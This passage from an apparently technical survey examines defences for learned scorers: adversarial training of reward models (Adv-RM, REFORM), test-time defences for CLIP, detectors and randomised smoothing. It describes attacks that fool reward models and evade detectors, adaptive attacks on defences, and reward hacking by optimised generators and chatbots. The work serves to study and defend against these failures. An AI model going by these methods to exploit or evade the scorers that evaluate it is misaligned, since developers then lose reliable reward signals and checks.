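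The training had covered only small changes to photographs and never included static, so the benefit evidently extends some way beyond the inputs used in training. But the pictures came from one kind of search, and another kind might still find high-scoring nonsense. Unlike Freiberger and colleagues, the team did not try to make a single image score highly for many captions. The robust classifiers that Salvatore and colleagues measured still accepted images that people could not recognise.

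### Reward models

A small adversarial change to a photograph leaves its correct label unchanged. Text has no similarly simple limit on the size of a change that guarantees this, so adversarial training of a reward model needs another way to check that the answers it finds are bad.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, rely on a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target model $R_1$ rates highly and the other model $R_2$ rates poorly. The attacker's reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

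$$\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary answers to that prompt, $\lambda$ is a weight of about 10, and the constant $C$ ensures that the second case is always worse than the first. The attacker must therefore beat ordinary answers on $R_1$ before it gains anything from a low $R_2$.

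The attack worked on large public reward models. Human judges agreed that the overrated answer was the worse one in 100% of cases for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79% for a Nemotron model with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts containing gibberish, and the larger one to answers without punctuation.

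Adv-RM repairs a reward model by adding about 1,000 preference pairs to its training data, each ranking an ordinary answer above an attack, and retraining the model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. This result covers only that attack, and new attacks broke KataGo even after nine rounds of adversarial training. Adv-RM also cannot find answers that both reward models overrate.

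Chatbots trained on the repaired model kept improving on the original chatbot for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional reward model. In a test with a gold model, like that of Gao and colleagues, the highest true quality rose only slightly. The main benefit is that quality falls later and less, which matters to a developer who can't tell exactly when to stop training.

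Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, let the reward model guide the search for its own errors. Their method, REFORM, uses a language model $\pi^-$ that has learned to give bad answers. It writes an answer one token at a time, choosing from the likeliest next tokens the $v$ that maximises

$$R(x,\,y_{<i}v)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,\,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $\alpha$ sets the importance of fluency. The result should be a readable bad answer with a high score. A similar search with a well-behaved language model finds good answers with low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for 5% of the training pairs, kept the variants that the reward model ranked wrongly, and retrained it with the correct order.

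The retrained models performed better on average when another language model rewrote answers to be wordier, repeat harmful phrases or misspell harmful words. They performed slightly worse when it put harmful words in capitals. Nobody optimised these changes against the reward model, so the test measures tolerance of unfamiliar writing more than resistance to optimised inputs.

Tamber and colleagues tested adversarial training against a stronger search, on the three kinds of text scorer they had attacked. For each text $x$ in the training data, their program makes an altered version $x'$ with a typing error, a gradient-guided token swap or an inserted sentence, and adds the penalty

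$$w\,\max\{0,\ s(x')-s(x)\}^2 .$$

The alteration is allowed to lower the score but not to raise it. The combined version also trains on small shifts of the token embeddings, found with a single PGD step. The table shows success rates before and after combined training, with the average number of editing steps in brackets.

| Attack | Dense retriever, before | After | Reward model, before | After |
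|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and misplaced words | 99.7% (63) | 93.5% (163) | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 100% (16) | 100% (24) | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Swaps proposed by a language model | 100% (34) | 100% (44) | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 31.2% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The contrastive retriever gained much less resistance to the editing attacks than the reward model did. The contrastive loss is probably not the reason, because the reranker has the same loss and gained more than the retriever, though it is also larger and has a different read-out.

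Tamber and colleagues also trained chatbots on the reward models with and without this treatment. The chatbot trained on the hardened reward model drifted less from its starting point. Under the stronger of two penalties on drift, a language model judge preferred this chatbot's answers in 46% of comparisons and the other's in 40%. They interpret these results as reduced reward hacking. The evidence is indirect, because the study has no gold score to show whether true quality fell as the reward rose, and the judge is itself a learned scorer.

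### Unseen attacks, larger budgets and the price

The combined training in the table above included every attack except the swaps proposed by a language model, and the reward model improved least against those swaps. Training on one kind of alteration could make another more effective. After rerankers were trained on typing errors alone, inserted sentences succeeded 23.0% of the time, up from 21.1%. Training on inserted sentences made rerankers easier to defeat by editing but made reward models harder to defeat that way. Combining several kinds of training gave the broadest protection, though a model trained on a single kind of attack sometimes resisted that attack better.

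Hardened image encoders lose their protection more gradually when changes exceed the size used in training. Croce's team trained encoders against changes of 4/255 and attacked them with changes of 8/255. The encoders were used to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. The attack reduced the detection rate from 91.6% to 4.2% for ordinary CLIP and from 92.2% to 75.0% for hardened CLIP. The rate fell from 86.8% to 12.7% for ordinary DINO and from 84.4% to 67.1% for hardened DINO. The attacker knew the encoder but not the labelled collection, so an attacker who knew both might do more damage.

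The reverse attack, which makes harmless pictures look pornographic, was harder to resist. Under this attack, hardened CLIP recognised only about half of the pictures as harmless. The team also combined hardened CLIP with a detector that the non-profit LAION uses to filter training data, and rejected a picture if either model flagged it. The combination caught 91.0% of attacked pornographic pictures, but it accepted only 9.3% of attacked harmless ones.

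Protection weakens as attackers are allowed larger changes to the image. LLaVA with its original encoder complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests when shown an unaltered image, 24 when the image was attacked at 16/255 and 36 at 64/255. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it complied with 13, 15 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that better attacks might lower their estimate of robustness. On similarity judgements, a large enough change reduced even the hardened encoders' accuracy to zero. Croce's team treats this as a check that its attack works, since a defence that seemed to survive any change would probably only be obscuring the gradients the attack relies on.

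Reward models lose little ordinary accuracy when trained to resist optimised inputs. On unaltered preference pairs, REFORM lost 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on another. Adv-RM gained 0.7 points on the RewardBench test, and combined training changed the average performance of Tamber's three scorers by less than a point each. However, Adv-RM took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for conventional reward and chatbot training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting chatbots worse.

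Text scorers may lose little accuracy partly because they become only moderately robust. This cannot explain the similarity scorers, which became both much more robust and more accurate. In the made-up example, the adversarially trained classifier lost accuracy because the weak properties did predict the class, as faint patterns in photographs predict labels. But if a scorer is meant to measure what people see, patterns that people cannot see carry little information about that quality, so the scorer may lose little accuracy by ignoring them.

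## Defences that leave the scoring model's weights unchanged

Adversarial training requires access to a scorer's weights and often costs clean accuracy. A developer can instead keep the scorer as it is and add a step around it, such as cleaning up the image, correcting its embedding, rejecting suspicious inputs or averaging the score over random noise. Let $s_D(x)$ be the score that the whole system returns, including the added step. A fair test lets the attacker search for

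$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ s_D(x+\delta).$$

An attack on the original score $s$ is a much weaker test, because it only measures whether the added step disrupts inputs made for the system without that step.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Gradient masking can stop PGD without removing any of the inputs that fool the model. A defence may round the pixels, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, or alter the image at random, which changes the direction of each gradient step. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for supervised image classifiers, all newly accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

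The attacks needed only two main techniques. If a step in the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker runs it normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of a faulty evaluation, such as a single-step attack beating one with many steps, or a larger perturbation budget failing to lower accuracy.

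The problem persists in a recent defence. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan trained a classifier on several noisy resolutions of each image at once and combined predictions from its intermediate layers. This method trains the ensemble instead of adding a defence to a fixed scorer. The classifier did well under standard attacks, and following its gradients produced patterns that looked like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of robustness.

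Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues re-evaluated the defence later that year and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradients. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, their adaptive attacks cut robust accuracy to below 15%, from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. A defence can therefore have recognisable gradients and do well against a fixed set of attacks without being robust.

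### Attacking the image a second time

The first test-time defence designed for CLIP pushes a suspicious image away from wherever the attacker put it. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, had noticed that attacked images are oddly stable. A little random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of ordinary photographs. Their method, Test-time Counterattacks (TTC), adds random noise $n$ and computes

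$$\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|},$$

where $f$ is CLIP's image encoder. If the ratio is below 0.2, TTC treats the image as attacked. It then uses PGD to find a change of at most 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position. This counterattack has no information about the correct class, so it may also move the embedding in an unhelpful direction.

With attacks of 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. Replacing the optimised counterattack with random noise of the same size gave only 3.9%, so most of the gain came from the optimisation. Against attacks of 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five counterattack steps instead of two, and accuracy under attack was 20.6%. The extra steps reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 49.4% to 34.0%, compared with 59.7% for CLIP without the defence.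 The right number of steps depends on the strength of the attack, which a defender does not know.

TTC scored higher than FARE and TeCoA, which reached 20.0% and 26.5% accuracy at 1/255, but the comparison was unequal. The attacker used the fine-tuned encoders' own weights to attack them, but targeted CLIP without the defence when attacking TTC. FARE and TeCoA were also fine-tuned only on Tiny ImageNet. Adding TTC to the FARE encoder raised its accuracy to 33.9% against an attacker unaware of TTC, so the two approaches can work together.

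### Correction from altered copies

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects the image's embedding and leaves the pixels unchanged. It makes five copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. These changes disturb the attacker's pattern more than the subject of the picture. If the image was attacked, the shifts from its embedding to those of the copies point in nearly the same direction, while for an ordinary photograph they vary widely in direction. When the shifts' average cosine similarity to their mean exceeds 0.85, ATAC adds seven times the mean shift to the embedding to estimate what it was before the attack.

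Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, use 32 copies with random changes of perspective and average their embeddings into an anchor. Let $z$ be the image's own embedding, $\theta$ the angle between $z$ and the anchor, and $u$ the direction from $z$ towards it. The corrected embedding is

$$\tilde z=\cos(\beta\theta)\,z+\sin(\beta\theta)\,u .$$

With $\beta=1$, the image would land exactly on the anchor. AGC sets $\beta$ between 0.45 and 2.25, using larger values when the copies agree with each other but differ from the original. An image that looks attacked can therefore end up well beyond the anchor.

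The results look almost too good, because both ATAC and AGC were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. With attacks of 4/255, ATAC classified 80.9% of attacked images and 60.2% of clean ones correctly over 13 datasets. AGC reached 82.9% on attacked images and 56.7% on clean ones over eight datasets. On satellite photographs, its accuracy was 93.4% under attack and 30.0% without. Averaging the predictions for AGC's altered copies without the correction gave 40.0% under attack, so more than half of its robust accuracy depends on the correction.

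*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can do better under attack than on clean images. The usual evaluation attacks every test image, including those that CLIP already gets wrong. PGD has to use the correct label to lower that label's probability, so the change it makes to the image contains information about the label. A defence that reverses the change can recover that label.

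A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that $u$ is now the direction towards the correct class, that the attack moves the embedding from $z$ to $z-au$, and that the defence moves it back by $k$ times that distance. The result is

$$z-au+kau=z+(k-1)au .$$

If $k$ is greater than 1, the corrected embedding is closer to the right class than the unaltered image's embedding. The advantage grows with $a$, so a stronger attack helps the defence more.

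Malik and colleagues confirmed this with two earlier correction methods. These methods fixed almost none of the images that CLIP had misclassified when there was no attack, but up to about two thirds of them after an attack. Reported robust accuracy reached 85.3%, above CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5%. When the team attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly, robust accuracy did not exceed 66.5% in any setting.

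Su and Balogh's own tests of ATAC support the same conclusion. Its accuracy across six datasets fell from 81.4% to 35.4% when the attack aimed at a particular wrong class instead of moving away from the correct one, and to 37.5% when the attack used no label and only pushed the embedding away from its original position. ATAC still did far better than undefended CLIP in both tests, so it does not depend entirely on leaked labels.

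In another test, ATAC's average accuracy rose to 88.7% when the attacker's budget increased to 127.5/255. No defence can be that robust, because this budget lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. A fixed classifier must give all those grey images the same answer, so it could classify at most 10% of CIFAR-10 correctly. ATAC's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.3%, so the attack had missed changes that would have caused many more errors.

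### Measuring the response to noise

The stability of attacked images that TTC relies on disappears when the noise is stronger. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Beyond False Stability* that strong noise moves the embeddings of attacked images further than those of clean ones. Other alterations, such as changes of colour or geometry, had the same effect, but the difference between attacked and clean images largely vanished in adversarially trained models. Using strong noise to decide when to apply TTC raised the average of its clean and robust accuracy from 65.7% to 71.4% on eight datasets.

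ReACT-CLIP compares the two levels of noise. If weak noise moves the embedding by $d_{\text{low}}$ and stronger noise by $d_{\text{high}}$, it computes

$$r(x)=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},$$

which tends to be larger for stronger attacks. The defence then averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies, using more noise when $r$ is larger, and moves the image's embedding twice the distance to that average. To protect clean images, it also measures how much the class probabilities change after a mild alteration. It applies the correction only if the sum of this measure and $r$ is at least 0.7.

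On 12 datasets, ReACT-CLIP's clean accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 66.5% for CLIP alone. Its accuracy under attack was 58.5% at a budget of 1/255, 61.0% at 4/255, 59.9% at 8/255 and 59.8% at 16/255. The attack did not alter images that CLIP had already misclassified, so these figures avoid the problem of leaked labels. In the same test, TTC's accuracy fell from 32.4% at 1/255 to 5.5% at 16/255.

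The almost constant accuracy is still a warning sign. An attacker who may change each pixel by 16/255 can also use any change of 1/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, and it cannot exceed 58.5% at any of the larger budgets. The higher measured figures show that stronger attacks on this defence exist. This is unsurprising because the attacker in these tests, even when using AutoAttack, did not know about ReACT-CLIP and optimised against CLIP alone.

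### Attackers who know the defence

Su and Balogh attacked ATAC and TTC with full knowledge of how each works. Their Lure attack on ATAC makes the shifts of the altered copies agree, so that the correction switches on, and maximises the loss of the corrected embedding. Their Avoid attack is designed to keep the correction off while fooling the original CLIP. They also attacked TTC in two similar ways, one of which Xing and colleagues had proposed. On six datasets, ATAC had kept 76.7% accuracy and TTC 16.5% against an attacker unaware of the defence. Lure reduced these figures to 7.2% and 1.3%, and Avoid reduced them to 24.3% and 2.8%.

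The table compares the four defences at a budget of 4/255. The averages cover different datasets, and the last column comes from the six datasets used for the Lure attack.

| Defence | Clean, CLIP alone | Clean, defended | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 61.5% | 56.0% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | 62.6% | 60.2% | 80.9% | 7.2% |
| AGC | 57.4% | 56.7% | 82.9% | Not reported |
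| ReACT-CLIP | 66.5% | 65.4% | 61.0% | Not reported |

The large difference between TTC and ATAC in the fourth column shrinks to six percentage points in the last. Even 7.2% may be too high, because the adaptive attacks took only ten steps and a stronger attack could lower it. Like ATAC, AGC and ReACT-CLIP estimate a direction from altered copies and move the embedding along it, so their figures also need testing against adaptive attacks before anyone relies on them.

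Malik and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume the attacker is unaware of the defence, since anyone can download CLIP and attack it without knowing what each user has added. This is reasonable for a picture that someone posts on the web in the hope of fooling many systems, but much less reasonable for an attacker who can query the defended system and see how its outputs change.

The assumption fails when a developer trains a generator on the score. If the developer adds ATAC to a CLIP reward, the generator receives the corrected score from the first step of training and can learn to exploit it. Only the figures for adaptive attacks are relevant to reward hacking, and even they concern slightly altered photographs, not images from a trained generator.

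### Detectors

ATAC and ReACT-CLIP each use a detector to select which images to correct. A system can also use a detector alone and leave flagged images unscored. Among images that CLIP had classified correctly, ReACT-CLIP's detector let through 95.4% of clean images and flagged 93.2% of those attacked at 1/255. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

Detectors also do well on known fooling images. One identified the CLIPMasterPrints of Freiberger and colleagues with 99.01% accuracy. Chen and colleagues reached 91% on FoCLIP's images by looking for the sharp drop in CLIP score that occurs when these images are converted to greyscale.

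Even 99% accuracy can be too low for a detector if fooling images are rare. Suppose a detector is right about 99% of normal images and 99% of fooling images, and one image in 10,000 is a fooling image. In a collection of a million, it will catch 99 of the 100 fooling images and wrongly flag about 10,000 normal ones. A search engine could tolerate these false alarms if it only checked images that rank first for many unrelated queries, but not if it deleted every flagged image.

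A more basic difficulty is that a detector is itself a learned or hand-made scorer. If $d(x)$ is its suspicion score and it rejects anything above $c$, an attacker can maximise

$$s(x)-\lambda\max\{0,\ d(x)-c\},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search avoids detection. To evade the greyscale test, an attacker could raise the scores of the colour picture and its greyscale version together. An accuracy measured on existing fooling images does not cover images made this way.

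Earlier work gives good reason to expect such attacks to succeed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors by including them in the attack. The Avoid attack on ATAC did something similar and lowered accuracy by about 52 points. A detector can still make an attack require more computation or become easier to notice, because the search has to find an input that both scores highly and passes the detector. How much the detector helps depends on how many high-scoring inputs it accepts, which can only be measured by searching against both models.

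### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof that holds for any attacker, including one who knows the defence. Instead of classifying an image once, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that if the top class has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other class at most $p_B$, then no change of total length less than

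$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is 0.58. The theorem makes no assumption about how the classifier works or learned, so it applies to supervised and contrastive models alike.

Ordinary networks classify very noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead left an existing classifier unchanged and put an existing diffusion model in front of it to remove most of the noise. This guaranteed correct answers for 71% of ImageNet images against any change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5.

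That guarantee covers only small changes. A total length of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical image, changes each value by only about 0.33/255, while a change of 4/255 in every value has a length of 6.1. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so they have to be estimated by sampling. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% risk of error, the largest radius that sampling can establish is about $3.8\sigma$. To cover changes of 4/255 in every value, $\sigma$ would therefore have to be at least 1.6, and since pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise that strong would hide the picture.

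Scores raise a further problem. Let $\bar s(x)$ be the average score over the noise, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A related result by Salman and colleagues (2019) implies that

$$\bar s(x+\delta)\le\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar s(x))+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This limits how much an attacker can gain, but the limit is weak because CLIP scores occupy a narrow band. An unrelated picture might score 0.1 for a text and a true match 0.3. Rescaling from the full range of −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1 turns these scores into 0.55 and 0.65. With $\sigma=0.25$, the formula rules out a rise from 0.55 to 0.65 only for image changes with a Euclidean length below 0.065, or about 0.04/255 per pixel value if spread evenly.

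The proof also does not show that an answer is right. If a classifier labels an image of static "ostrich" under almost every draw of noise, smoothing certifies that label as strongly as a correct one. It therefore offers no guarantee against fooling inputs, which need not start near a normal image. ReACT-CLIP also averages over Gaussian noise, but the proof does not cover it because it uses only ten noisy copies, moves beyond their average and varies the noise with the input.

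### Smoothing the reward during training

Smoothing may be more useful in training a generator, where the developer wants a better direction for updates rather than a guarantee. Some methods train a diffusion model by backpropagating the reward model's gradient through the finished image into the generator's weights. If tiny changes to the image raise the reward steeply, following this gradient can increase the score without improving the picture.

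Reward-sharpness-aware fine-tuning, a method presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, leaves the reward model unchanged but takes gradients from a flatter version of its score. It perturbs both the generated images and the generator's weights while computing the update. The idea resembles judging an image by the worst score in its neighbourhood, which for a small distance $\rho$ is approximately

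$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla_x s(x)\|_2 .$$

This measure lowers an image's high score more when that score depends on a precise pattern of pixels than when it is stable. Each kind of perturbation reduced reward hacking on its own, and using both reduced it further.

The generator here trains against the modified score, so it can adapt to the defence, unlike the attackers in most tests of CLIP defences. The defence should help most against sharp errors, which disappear when an image changes slightly, and less against errors that persist across similar images. The high scores HPS gives to over-saturated colours are probably a persistent error, since a slightly altered over-saturated image is still over-saturated. For such errors, a developer still needs a scorer with different faults or a limit on how far training can change the generator.
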